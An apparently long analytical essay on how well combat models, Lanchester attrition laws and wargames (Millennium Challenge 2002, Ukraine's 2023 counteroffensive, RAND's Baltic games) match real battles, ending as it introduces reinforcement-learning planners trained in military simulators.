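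D. Willard, studying battles from 1618 to 1905, plotted the ratio of the two sides' casualties against the ratio of their numbers, both on logarithmic scales. Under the square law, the linear law or a mixture of the two, the slope would lie between 0 and 1, so outnumbering the enemy would raise the enemy's share of the casualties or leave it unchanged. Willard's slopes ran from −0.27 to −0.87. Janice Fain (1977, reprinted by the Dupuy Institute) repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and got −0.59. At that slope, a side that outnumbers its enemy two to one takes about 50% more casualties, relative to the enemy's, than it would with equal numbers.

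Commanders often bring large forces against strong positions, which raise the attacker's losses, so this result doesn't show that extra soldiers do harm. When Fain replaced the number of soldiers with a score that also reflected weapons, terrain, weather, posture and sometimes morale, the slope rose to 0.47, which is within the expected range. However, analysts had assigned these scores when they already knew the battles' results, and Fain admitted that the change somewhat distorted Lanchester's idea.

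Fain also mentions an earlier study of Korean War battles that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13%. The simulated units had to follow the same tactics as the real ones. A planner who doesn't yet know what tactics the enemy will use cannot give them to a simulation.

Exercises come closer to the square law's assumptions. At the US Army's National Training Center, units fight in open desert with devices that register each hit, so soldiers can see their targets and know when they have destroyed one. Johnson analysed engagements there and found that the logarithmic law fitted better than the square law even under these conditions. He attributed the difference to poor fire control and to suppression, in which soldiers under fire take cover and stop shooting, so doubling the size of a force may not double its fire.

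The historical records limit what such tests can show. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, put 601 battles into a computer database for the US Army. They found typing errors, omissions and ill-defined categories that weakened some results and ruled out other analyses. They had no figures for each side's strength during a battle, so a researcher using the data can compare only the start and end of an attrition curve. The database also had too few battles for them to run every statistical test they wanted.

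### A test of a whole model on 76 engagements

A model that accounts for terrain, surprise and unit quality could do better than Lanchester's attrition equations alone. In 1996 and 1997, the Dupuy Institute tested its own Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM), which estimates who wins a ground battle, how far the attacker advances and how many casualties each side takes. The test used 76 engagements of roughly battalion size, fought between 1918 and 1983.

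The design had several advantages. Different historians had assembled the data earlier for other purposes, and the Institute published the results battle by battle. One person ran the model and another, Christopher Lawrence, evaluated the output. But the Institute also sells the model, used whatever engagements it had data for instead of a random sample, and had to estimate some force strengths and losses, notably in Vietnam, where the archives were closed.

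On the first run, the model treated the soldiers on both sides as equally good and gave the right result in 68% of the engagements. Always picking the larger side would have been right in 67%, or one engagement fewer.

The Institute then calculated from each first run how much better one side must have fought to produce the real result. When it entered this figure as a "combat effectiveness value" and reran the model, the score rose to 84%. This score does not measure forecasting ability, because the values came from the battles the model was supposed to predict. Lawrence acknowledged that the exercise would be meaningless unless an army's value stayed fairly steady from one battle to the next.

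The model first got four Falklands battles wrong, and correcting the results required British values of 2.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 1.9 relative to the Argentines. These are similar enough to suggest a real difference in troop quality. Other values look more like corrections for faults in the model. To reproduce the American victory at Chaudun in 1918, the Institute had to give the Americans a value of 2.5, which Lawrence called "outrageously high". In two other First World War engagements, adding the value turned a correct result into a wrong one.

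Unit quality mattered most in the engagements after 1945. The larger side won only 47% of these, compared with 87% in the Second World War, so troop numbers alone predicted the winner no better than chance. With the effectiveness values included, the model predicted 97% of them correctly. A staff using such a model before a battle would have to judge how well each side would fight, and a wrong judgement could reverse the prediction.

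The model was less accurate on casualties, as the Institute reported in a second set of articles. Attackers lost 9.5% of their force on average, but the model predicted 5.75%. Defenders lost 26.6%, but the model predicted 17.9%. These predictions already included a fourfold increase for the First World War, which one of Lawrence's colleagues had added from experience. At Tu-Vu in Indochina, 7,000 Viet Minh attacked 420 Moroccan soldiers. The attackers lost 1,200 and the defenders 250, but the model predicted 208 and 140. Lawrence concluded that the model could not represent a side willing to fight at any cost.

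Lawrence then looked for corrections. The model had underestimated casualties in short battles, so he scaled up its predicted losses for any battle of under four hours as if it had lasted four. The model had also underestimated casualties in seven battles against the Japanese, and multiplying both sides' predicted losses by 2.5 removed most of that error. He expected this multiplier to be too high for other armies that put the mission far above their soldiers' lives, such as the Viet Cong, but it was not. It wholly or partly explained the error in 15 of the 20 post-1945 battles for which the model's figures were clearly too low. This is better evidence for the multiplier than its fit to the original seven battles, though Lawrence chose which armies belonged in the group after seeing how they had fought.

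With both corrections, the model's estimate of the attacker's losses was within 5 percentage points of the actual figure in 60 to 75% of battles, depending on the period. For defenders, it was within 10 points in 55 to 75%. Lawrence had used these same battles to find the corrections, and he planned a second test on new ones.

### The "base of sand"

*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), written for the research organisation RAND by two experienced military modellers, argued that the Defense Department's whole approach to combat modelling was "fatally flawed". The department, it said, spent heavily on computers, networks and displays but little on checking whether the models were right. Organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster, or because it agreed with a senior officer's impressions. Some detailed models predicted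 loss rates far higher than any in the historical record.

In several of their examples, officers learned false lessons from such models. Large wargames divided the map into hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its region, so officers learned that certain regions were impassable when they were not. Other games underestimated the effects of surprise, fast movement and attacks from the flank, so officers learned that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. Planning software that searches for high scores in these games would repeat the same errors. It would never propose an attack through the supposedly impassable region or a surprise attack by a smaller force, so its users would see no failed plan that revealed the error.

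Davis and Blumenthal also describe times when the models could not help with a pending decision. In 1989, NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could hold its front, and analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost exclusively with American forces on the defensive.

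A 1975 RAND study, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), called for moving talent from building models to gathering evidence. A later report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as relatively primitive.

In 2018, the Army modellers Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer answered the criticism by writing that models of complex human behaviour seldom lend themselves to tests of outputs such as attrition. The Dupuy Institute's *Validating Attrition* (2019) replied that attrition is exactly what modellers should test, and that several organisations had done so. The Army's own analysis centre, for example, had tested its Concepts Evaluation Model on the Ardennes data. The three Army modellers also said they check the physical parts of their simulations, such as weapon effects, against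 approved data. Lawrence's *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019) accepts this for comparing one weapon with another but not for comparing units, because units contain people.

The modellers are right about the difficulty, since every test above ran into missing data or unmeasured human factors. But these gaps are also a reason to trust the output less. If modellers fill them with expert judgement, a simulated result partly restates what the experts already believed.

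### When reinforcements make a side lose

Better data would not remove every problem, because even a very simple model can behave erratically. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, by the RAND researchers Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), describes a deterministic model (one without chance) in which each side decides whether to call in reinforcements according to the state of the battle. Giving a side more forces could make its result worse, which is called non-monotonic behaviour.

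In a made-up example, Blue has 500 soldiers at the front and 750 in reserve, two hours away. At the start of each hour, Blue calls the reserve if Red outnumbers the front line by at least two to one. Each soldier on either side puts 0.2 opponents out of action per hour. The table shows the battle when Red attacks with 990 soldiers and with 1,000.

| Hour | Blue and Red if Red starts with 990 | Blue and Red if Red starts with 1,000 |
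|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 and 990 | 500 and 1,000; Blue calls the reserve |
| 1 | 302 and 890; Blue calls the reserve | 300 and 900 |
| 2 | 124 and 830 | 870 and 840, as the reserve arrives |
| 3 | 750 and 805; the reserve arrives after the front line has gone | 702 and 666 |
| Winner | Red | Blue |

With ten extra soldiers, Red loses a battle it would otherwise have won, because Blue calls for help an hour earlier. Such reversals are common in the RAND model. If Blue starts with 450 soldiers, for example, the winner changes many times as Red's starting strength rises from 700 to 1,800. Dewar and colleagues linked the reversals to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and showed that larger and more complex models can produce them too.

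Some of this may be realistic, since real commanders react to thresholds. But a plan that depends on attacking with 990 soldiers rather than 1,000 is useless, because no headquarters knows its own strength or the enemy's rules that precisely. Software that searches thousands of plans is likely to find such lucky combinations, with scores inflated by the optimizer's curse.

Analysts can reduce the effect by varying the inputs at random and averaging many runs. But Lucas (1997) shows in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that the results can depend substantially on where the analyst adds randomness and how much.

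### When a wrong model still ranks plans correctly

Modellers often reply that they do not use simulations to forecast battles, and that a model can be wrong about how many soldiers will die but right about which of two plans is better. The journal version of the RAND study, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), notes that this defence requires monotonic results. If extra strength can make a side's simulated result worse, a better score does not reliably indicate a better option.

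Where results are monotonic, a model with inaccurate scores can still rank two plans correctly. If it scores plan A 12 points above plan B, the ranking is correct as long as the model overrates A by less than 12 points more than it overrates B. This condition is easiest to meet when the plans are alike in everything the model gets wrong. For example, a model that underestimates losses on a route will probably overrate two plans by similar amounts if both use that route, even at different times of day.

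This requirement is harder to meet when plans trade one kind of advantage for another. Suppose Blue has 1,000 soldiers and can either add 200 more or make the existing ones 30% more effective. The table gives the largest Red force, with soldiers of ordinary effectiveness, that Blue could match.

| Option | Under the square law | Under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 ordinary soldiers | 1,200 | 1,200 |
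| 1,000 soldiers, each 30% more effective | 1,140 | 1,300 |

The square law gives more weight to the number of soldiers, relative to their quality, than the linear law does. Both laws fitted the Iwo Jima data well, so a modeller choosing between more soldiers and better ones could validate either law on that battle and then recommend the wrong option. Under both laws, however, 1,200 soldiers are better than 1,000 of the same quality. A ranking that holds under every law consistent with the evidence is much safer to use than one that depends on the choice of law.

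A model can also support a choice if its errors are known to favour the option that loses in the model. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls this an *a fortiori* argument. In Hodges's example, the Air Force's spare-parts models made breakdowns look more predictable than they were, which favoured supply systems that relied on forecasts. If a system designed to respond quickly to surprises did better even in such a model, its advantage should be larger in reality.

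The JANUS combat simulation let new weapons work as advertised, so a weapon that did badly in JANUS would probably do badly in war, but one that did well might still fail. Similarly, if a plan fails in a simulation where supplies always arrive on time, that is evidence against the plan, but success there doesn't show that the plan would survive a delay. To draw these conclusions, the analyst needs evidence from outside the model about whether its errors help or hurt the weapon or plan being tested. Hodges warns that this becomes harder to establish as models grow more complicated.

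Hodges argues that a bad model can be used to generate ideas but not to confirm them. A staff could use one to find an unfamiliar route and then send a patrol to look at it. The model would have been useful even if its estimate of losses was worthless.

Tests against recorded battles give little direct evidence about whether a model ranks plans correctly. Each side in a battle followed one plan, and there are no casualty figures for the plans the commanders rejected. A model could therefore reproduce a battle closely and still be wrong about what a different plan would have achieved.

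### Validation practice and recent audits

The Defense Department has formal rules for validating and approving models, but comparisons with real battles remain rare. Hodges wrote in 1991 that validating a combat model usually meant checking whether its output looked reasonable and changing the model if it did not. The Dupuy Institute, which sells a rival model and so has an interest in the claim, says it knows of no major validation by anyone else in the past 25 years. The closest it found was the testing of a Joint Staff tool for training campaign planners, described in a 2017 report. The tool's developers checked it against a rule of thumb about force ratios and three cases from the wars with Iraq. The results for ground combat and close air support matched history, but the developers could not validate air attacks on targets behind the front. In all three cases American forces fought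 Iraqi ones, so the tests provide little evidence about a war against an equal opponent.

Researchers also test models against other models. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) estimates the rates in Lanchester's equations from the casualties in a detailed simulation of two forces meeting on the move, then tests whether the equations reproduce those casualties. If the match is good, an analyst could use the equations in place of the slower simulation, but the equations would carry over any errors in it.

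Instrumented exercises offer data from real people and vehicles. A dissertation published by RAND used National Training Center records to measure how often weapons hit, how fast they fire, how far units spread out and how quickly they move. It compared these figures with those in the JCATS simulation. Nobody in an exercise fears death, so such data is better for checking movement than when soldiers stop fighting.

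Official audits from 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with the testing of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Defense Department needs to update its policies to support its plans for modernising tests. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO visited the main test agencies of the Army, Navy and Air Force for that audit, partly to understand how they use simulation. In June 2026, GAO warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the Pentagon's independent testing office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Good weapon tests would improve the range and accuracy figures in a simulation, but would not show whether the simulation combines those figures correctly when whole units fight.

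### New weapons

A historical test checks a model only against the weapons and methods used in the battles tested. The TNDM's casualty estimates had to be quadrupled for battles in 1918 but needed no such general increase for the Second World War. An analyst who tuned the model to 1918 and used it to plan for 1940 would have applied the wrong multiplier, and no data available beforehand would have revealed the mistake.

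Helmbold and Khan had to assume that long-term trends in their 601 battles could be extended into the future with reasonable confidence. That assumption called for caution because they had to analyse the Second World War separately as an anomaly. Davis and Blumenthal expected even the plentiful data from the 1991 war with Iraq to be of limited use for the next generation of weapons.

For a new weapon such as an attack drone, engineers can measure speed, range and accuracy on a test site. But there are no historical figures for how soldiers will behave under constant observation from the air, or how soon the enemy will learn to jam the drone's signals, so analysts have to guess. RAND's *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* recommends varying all such guesses together, over their whole plausible range, to see which conclusions still hold. If plan A beats plan B only when the enemy takes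 more than a month to develop jamming, the staff at least knows which assumption its choice depends on.

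## Wargames compared with the wars that followed

The combat models that analysts have tested against recorded battles have no thinking enemy. Wargames do, which should help with the hardest fault to correct in planning software, a wrong model of the opponent. The evidence on whether wargames help comes from a few games about conflicts that later became real wars or came close.

### Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive

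In early 2023, Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight large tabletop wargames to plan an offensive in southern Ukraine that would reach the Sea of Azov and cut the land route between Russia and occupied Crimea. *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive* (Mazurenko, 2023) summarises the Washington Post's interviews with more than thirty officials. In the most optimistic scenario, Ukrainian forces reached the sea in 60 to 90 days and lost 30 to 40% of their soldiers and equipment. US intelligence agencies gave the offensive an even chance of success.

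American planners wanted a single concentrated attack, starting in mid-April. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the original plan for twelve armoured and mechanised brigades to break through on a 30 km front, isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days and then advance towards Melitopol. Speed would keep most Russian troops out of the battle, so the attackers would have to beat only six regiments. According to officials quoted in *Ukraine's offensive*, when the planners ran the wargames they expected heavy early losses but assumed that Kyiv would accept them to achieve a breakthrough.

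Officers of the newly formed 47th Mechanized Brigade, which was to lead the main attack, planned assaults at a NATO base in Germany using KORA, a wargame simulator designed for NATO forces. The program then showed them how the Russians might respond, where the brigade could break through and where it would suffer losses. The officers began with imaginary operations on foreign soil, then practised the coming offensive with commanders of other brigades. Ivan Shalamaha, the deputy commander, told The Washington Post before the attack that the simulation had shown the officers their shortcomings. The newspaper also reported critics' warning that Ukraine lacked the modern fighter jets this style of attack normally relies on.

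There was little time for fuller rehearsals. Lasch (2023), in *Simulation Support to the Ukrainian Armed Forces*, writes that the US Army in Europe typically needs a year to plan a multinational exercise. Lasch and a colleague, acting as private citizens, taught Ukrainian staff to use a version of the tank simulator *Steel Beasts* that sells to gamers for $115. It could link only eight computers and cover 20 km by 20 km, but Lasch judged it good enough for a battalion staff to practise its procedures. That is a sensible standard for training, but a simulator can meet it without being accurate enough to test whether a plan will work.

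The offensive began in early June. On the night of 7 June, the 47th set out to advance nearly nine miles (14 km) in 24 hours and reach the village of Robotyne. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports that the soldiers met far more mines than they had expected. A captured Russian map listed more than 20,000 in an area of about four miles by four. The crews had learned to drive their Bradley fighting vehicles on smooth ground in Germany, and on soft soil they struggled to stay within the narrow cleared lanes. Antitank missiles hit some vehicles, others swerved onto mines, and Russian helicopters and drones attacked the resulting jam. On the fourth day Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's top commander, halted the armoured assaults and sent infantry forward on foot in groups of about ten.

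| | The plan | The offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-April | Early June |
| Direction | One concentrated attack in the south | Three separate attacks |
| Russian forces to overcome in the main sector | Six regiments | 105,000 troops |
| Capture of Robotyne | First day | 28 August |
| Advance | To the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days, at best | About 12 miles (19 km) in nearly six months |

This gap had several causes. The planners had the wrong figure for minefield density. Some of their information was probably also out of date, because the Russians kept fortifying during a delay of about seven weeks to the start.

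Russian forces also changed their methods after the attack began. Bajc (2025), a US Army captain, reports in *Blocked and Bloodied* that Russian engineers increased the standard depth of a minefield from 120 to 500 metres. The usual American tool for clearing a lane is a line charge, a rope of explosives that a rocket pulls across the mines. The first charge clears 100 metres and each further one adds about 85, so a lane through 120 metres takes two charges and a lane through 500 metres takes six. Ukraine therefore needed three times as many charges per lane, soon after the first attacks had disabled some 60% of its mine-clearing equipment.

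Finally, the measure of success in the games differed from Zaluzhny's. American officers thought that heavy losses at the start would save lives by shortening the war, while Zaluzhny gave more weight to preserving vehicles that Ukraine could not easily replace. In the games, Kyiv accepted losses to achieve a breakthrough. When Zaluzhny faced the same choice in the field, he decided within four days not to accept them.

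### Was the plan wrong, or did nobody carry it out?

RUSI judges that the concept was sound but that neither Ukraine nor its partners put it into practice. Western governments lost four months deciding what to send, so only part of the promised equipment arrived in time and the brigades had too little training on it. Ukraine kept its experienced troops on the defensive and let new ones lead the attack. About 70% of the 47th Brigade's soldiers had never been in combat. Ukraine also divided its ammunition and specialist equipment among several attacks. The most serious planning error, according to RUSI, was hoping that a sudden attack would make the Russians flee, as they had near Kharkiv in 2022.

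Accounts differ on why Ukraine divided its forces. According to The New York Times' *Key takeaways from United States’ secret military partnership with Ukraine*, Zaluzhny accepted the strategy agreed after wargames at an American base in Wiesbaden, but President Zelensky then sided with a rival general who wanted to attack at Bakhmut in the east. The Washington Post reports that Ukraine divided its forces because its leaders feared that Russia would take ground in the east if they moved too many troops south.

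Others think the games misrepresented the war. A senior Ukrainian military official, quoted by Mazurenko, said that war-gaming "doesn't work" because NATO had no experience of a war like this one. In Meduza's *‘Not one Western general would fight without air superiority’*, the military analyst Dmitry Kuznets argues that a commander under artillery and drone fire can coordinate a battalion at most, so massing several brigades for one blow was never an option. He also argues that an attacker without air superiority cannot stop enemy reserves from arriving and closing any breakthrough.

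The offensive cannot settle this dispute, because the officers had gamed one attack in April and the offensive opened with three in June. Some of the fighting is still relevant. On 4 June, near the village of Novodarivka, a company tried to clear a single lane with two mine-clearing vehicles. Its wheeled troop carriers bogged down, and two Russian tanks destroyed the column from 800 metres. A second company tried further west, left its lane in haste and lost the use of every vehicle. This supports RUSI's explanation, because better reconnaissance, more engineers and more practice might have opened these lanes, while more brigades waiting in the rear would not have.

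But RUSI also found that mine-clearing vehicles had become very vulnerable, and that drones and long-range weapons made an attacker's supply routes easy to hit. A concentrated attack would have faced both dangers. Even well-conducted assaults made slow progress. At Rivnopil, Ukrainian troops used smoke and a visible advance to distract the defenders on one side while a platoon cleared paths on the other. The Russians retreated, but only to their next positions. Bajc puts Ukrainian advances at 700 to 1,200 metres a week. At the higher rate, an army would cover about 15 km in 90 days.

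Under either explanation, the forces Ukraine had in June 2023 could not have carried out the plan. The explanations differ on whether a better-equipped force could have done so, and an army deciding what to buy needs to know that.

The same partners had used wargames with more success a year earlier. Lillis and Bertrand reported in *US war-gamed with Ukraine ahead of counteroffensive and encouraged more limited mission* (August 2022) that the games helped Ukraine estimate how large a force each option would need. Ukraine had first considered a broad offensive but narrowed it to the Kherson region, and it recaptured the city of Kherson that November. This is weak evidence for the games' advice, since nobody knows how the broader plan would have gone. Ukraine also retook nearly all of the Kharkiv region in less than a week that autumn, so gains outside Kherson were possible.

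### RAND's Baltic games

The planners of 2023 underrated the Russian army, but earlier wargames at RAND had overrated it. For eight years, RAND researchers had designed and run tabletop games about Russia, most of them about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, which belong to NATO. In mid-2022, a group of these researchers compared the games with the first months of the war in Ukraine. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) presents their conclusions.

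In the games, Russian ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders and had an even larger advantage in tanks and artillery. They often won, but only after hard fighting. In Ukraine, the Russian army had supply problems from very early in the war, which led the researchers to question whether it could have sustained a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. Russian troops also had worse equipment and training than expected. Russia had demonstrated advanced methods in small operations in Syria and eastern Ukraine but could not use them on a large scale.

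The games thus seem to have left out a constraint on supply and used a wrong value for troop quality. The second error involved distribution shift, because the evidence came from small operations and the games simulated a large one.

Another part of the gap arose because Moscow had expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and had not organised its invasion for a long fight. The Baltic games assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO, and that assumption may still be right. Gentile and colleagues warn against expecting Russia to misjudge its next enemy in the same way. An analyst who lowered Russia's strength in the Baltic games until the results matched the events of 2022 would be fitting the model to one badly planned invasion.

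Hodges describes *a fortiori* reasoning, by which a defence that holds against an overrated enemy should also hold against the real one. If the defence fails in the game, NATO could reject a workable plan or pay for more forces than it needs. Success in the game provides no such reassurance to an attacker planning against an underrated enemy, as in 2023.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known case of organisers overruling the enemy player. In 2000, Congress directed the Pentagon to explore how American forces would fight after 2010. The resulting exercise cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. Officers fought a simulated war on a computer network that linked 17 sites, while real troops trained at nine locations. According to the Israeli news outlet Ynet, the theory behind the exercise was that sharing information instantly among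 all the services would let American forces act faster than any enemy could follow. The American side, Blue, had to secure shipping lanes and disarm Red, a Gulf state resembling Iran.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. When Blue sent an ultimatum, he concluded that Blue had decided on war, and he attacked first. He sent orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, so Blue had no radio messages to intercept. He had worked out how many simultaneous threats would overwhelm the defences of Blue's ships, and he attacked them with low-flying aircraft, swarms of small boats, and missiles fired from the shore and from commercial vessels. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Blue lost 19 ships in ten minutes, including an aircraft carrier.

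An adjudicator ruled that the attack would not have happened in a real war and restored all but four of the ships. The organisers also forbade Red to start any fighting, to use chemical weapons or to fire on transport aircraft. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Van Riper gave up his command, and Blue won. He called the result "preordained" in his report. The official report described the exercise as a "major milestone" and the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

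The organisers had practical reasons for the restart. About a fifth of the participating forces were in live exercises, and airborne and amphibious units had only a short time to carry out their operations. If the war had ended on the first day, those units would have lost the training. Senior commanders also argued that participants would learn more by continuing. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on thinking like the enemy, says restoring the ships was legitimate if the exercise required it.

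This is a good defence of restoring the ships, and perhaps of the ban on shooting at transport aircraft, but it does not explain why Red could never again attack first. The second part of the exercise could still train troops. But because the organisers did not let Red act as a real opponent would, it could not test whether Blue's methods would defeat an enemy free to choose its own.

The first result is also open to doubt. Blue's ships were operating close to shore to avoid disrupting commercial shipping, and Ynet notes that Van Riper took advantage of this. If a real fleet would have stayed further out, his success partly resembles simulator exploitation. But Blue also had to limit its automatic defences because civilian ships and aircraft were nearby, and a real fleet in the Gulf would face the same problem. Replaying the attack with the fleet further out would have helped to distinguish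 between these explanations, but the new rules did not allow it.

The next war did not provide a clear test either. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, asked which lessons from the exercise might apply to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003. Jones argues that Red's victory foreshadowed the low-tech warfare that American troops met there. The comparison is loose, because Red won at sea and the Iraqi insurgents fought on land.

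### Games about a war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran in early 2026. In *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, Goldenberg (2026) recalls 15 years of playing in and helping to run wargames about such a conflict, at the Pentagon and elsewhere. Most of the games began with a limited clash, such as an Israeli strike, and the Iranian side usually retaliated with restraint to keep the United States out. Once American forces joined in and the Iranian side believed the regime's survival was at stake, it abandoned that restraint and attacked American bases, shipping and oil facilities across the region.

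Events followed both halves of this pattern. Iran limited its retaliation in exchanges with Israel in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 it struck Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Gulf. President Trump said nobody had told him Iran might respond by attacking Gulf countries. Goldenberg replies that experts considered this common wisdom, and concludes that either the president was not telling the truth or his administration had cut itself off from those experts.

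If this account is right, none of the seven sources of failure applies. The games had a realistic opponent, and the fault lay in whether and how the government used their results. The players also expected different behaviour in two situations and were right about both, which is more informative than a single lucky forecast.

However, Goldenberg wrote after the war had begun, as a critic of the president and a participant in the games. His article does not give the number of games or the number that ended differently. It also cannot establish whether the president's advisers were unaware of the results or knew them and judged the risk acceptable, which would be a different failure.

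### Two games about the invasion of Ukraine

War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War* describes a four-day game that a team at Marine Corps University played in the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian players attacked along routes very similar to those the real army took, and launched almost exactly as many air and missile strikes in the first 24 hours as Russia did. The team published its results during the war, so hindsight is less likely to have altered the record.

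The Russian players correctly guessed how many weapons Russia would use but not how it would use them. In the game, they aimed everything at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and had practically wiped out the air force by the third day. The real strikes hit a wider range of targets, and on the fifth day of the war Ukrainian pilots were still flying more than 30 missions a day.

In the second month of the war, the team reopened the game to look a year ahead. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published the results on 4 April 2022. The team at first believed that Russia would gradually wear down the Ukrainian army and occupy the whole country, but playing the game changed their minds. In the game, Russia's offensive ran out of strength well short of its aims, and all the players predicted a stalemate unless the two sides negotiated a settlement.

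They reached this conclusion even though some details were wrong. To save time, they assumed that Mariupol, Sumy and Konotop would fall, but only Mariupol did. The player acting as Vladimir Putin overruled his generals and ordered an attack on Odesa, whereas the real army concentrated on the east. But the team also tried the eastern option, and Russia ran out of strength there too, which makes the result more credible than if it had depended on guessing Russia's choice correctly.

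The game was less accurate about Ukraine's prospects. It ended with Ukraine unable to retake lost territory, but within eight months of publication, Ukraine had recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. The war reached a stalemate in 2023, later than the players expected.

The published account also shows how a forecast can depend on an adjudicator's estimate. The team credited Ukraine with 50 armed drones on near-constant patrol and assumed that one in ten destroyed a vehicle each day. That makes five vehicles a day, 150 a month and 1,350 by Christmas. Vehicle losses finally stopped the Russian offensives in the game. At a rate of one in twenty, drones would have destroyed only 675 vehicles, and the offensives might have lasted longer. The team thought one in ten was probably too low, but the figure was not based on any experiment or record of past battles.

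### Whether wargames predict

Many wargamers object to being judged on their forecasts. Goldenberg writes that the Iran games were about understanding the possible consequences of choices. Seapower quotes Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, who calls winning the wrong way to look at a wargame. A win shows one possible route to success, which would work in a real war only if every choice along it turned out the same way again. Planners can use a loss to identify how a force can fail and look for ways to prevent it. By this reasoning, a run of the 2023 games in which the offensive stalled would have been more useful to planners than the one in which it reached the sea.

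Wargamers have also defended the 2023 games by arguing that Ukraine did not adopt the plan the games produced, according to Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, an article on wargames before the First World War.

These replies are right about the players' choices, since a game about one concentrated attack does not predict what a president will decide when his generals disagree. But exploring the consequences of a choice still requires conditional predictions, such as how many vehicles a brigade will lose if it drives into a minefield. Adjudicators or models supply these predictions, and if the predictions are badly wrong, the players learn the wrong consequences. Sepinsky's argument for losing also depends on them, because a force can lose a game through a weakness it does not really have.

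Wargamers do not always keep to the distinction. The Marine Corps team advised great care in using a wargame to predict, but also wrote that the first game's accuracy had given them the confidence to look further into the future. In doing so, the team treated the game as a forecasting method with a good record.

### What a few remembered games can prove

Hindsight can change what people believe a game showed. Halstead gives the example of a 1905 British Army game about sending troops to Belgium. In the scenario, Germany invaded Belgium only after several months of war with France, using about seven corps. The players never tested these starting assumptions, which still remained in British strategy for years as if the game had established them. A modern British defence ministry handbook credits the game with anticipating the Schlieffen plan, Germany's scheme for attacking France through Belgium,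 although the organisers had written the German invasion of Belgium into the scenario.

Russian officers played a wargame in Kiev in April 1914, four months before Germany defeated a Russian invasion of East Prussia. Its main purpose was to persuade doubtful commanders that the general staff's plan was sound. The game began with a German offensive, and the Russians put most of their effort into fighting Austria-Hungary. The Russians in the east were rescued when the British army's arrival in France made Germany withdraw three corps. Writers on wargaming have wrongly claimed that Russian leaders ignored a warning from this game of the defeat in East Prussia.

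Luck can also make a game famous. Suppose ten teams each play a game about a coming war, and each has an independent 20% chance of matching the war's course by accident. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. People will remember a successful game and forget the others, especially if the others are secret.

Secrecy makes it hard to count the failures. The Pentagon took 11 years to answer Jones's request for Van Riper's report and then released only part of it. Much of what is known about the 2023 games comes from officials who spoke anonymously at a time when each side had reason to blame the other for the result. To measure how well wargames forecast, organisers would have to record their assumptions and results before a war and later publish all of them. They would also have to compare the results with other forecasts, for example by experts who had not played.

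A few cases can still prove that a particular error is possible, such as experienced officers misjudging a minefield or organisers removing the opponent's best moves. These cases cannot show how often such errors happen, or whether commanders who use wargames plan better than those who don't.

### From wargame results to software

Developers who tune planning software on wargame results would build the games' assumptions into it. Software trained on the second part of Millennium Challenge would learn that Red never attacks first. From the Marine Corps team's second game, it would learn that one drone in ten destroys a vehicle every day. The players knew, or could ask, which facts came from the rules and which from an opponent's decision, but a file of moves and outcomes includes that information only if someone recorded it.

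The software would also drop any precaution that these assumptions make useless. A human officer playing Blue after the restart would probably have kept some ships on guard out of professional habit, but an optimiser would move them to other tasks. A simulated opponent plays under whatever rules the developer gives it and can't protest against the restrictions and resign, as Van Riper could.

Wargames are also too few to train software on directly. The 2023 planners held eight, while reinforcement learning can require millions of practice steps. Developers would have to add simulated games, in which a program replaces the human opponent who makes a wargame useful.

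Human opponents' moves may be more useful for testing planning software than for training it. A developer could keep a surprise such as Van Riper's attack out of the training data and then check whether the software's plans survive it. If a plan fails, officers can decide whether the weakness is real or an artefact of the game. Passing the test shows only that the plan withstands one attack that somebody has already thought of.

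## Experiments with agents trained in simulated combat

Researchers can repeat an experiment with an agent trained in simulation and change one condition at a time, which they cannot do in a real war. But nearly all of these experiments also test the agent in simulation, so they measure how well it handles another simulated battle rather than a real one.

### How reinforcement learning produces a planner

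The developer has to define a state, a set of actions and a score. The table shows how Goecks and colleagues defined them for OpSim, a military simulator that helps staffs plan and follow missions.

| Part | Meaning | In OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| State | The information the agent receives at each step | 17 figures, including a unit's position, damage, ammunition and distance from its goal |
| Action | An order the agent can give | 12 orders, such as move forward, halt, fire and call for artillery |
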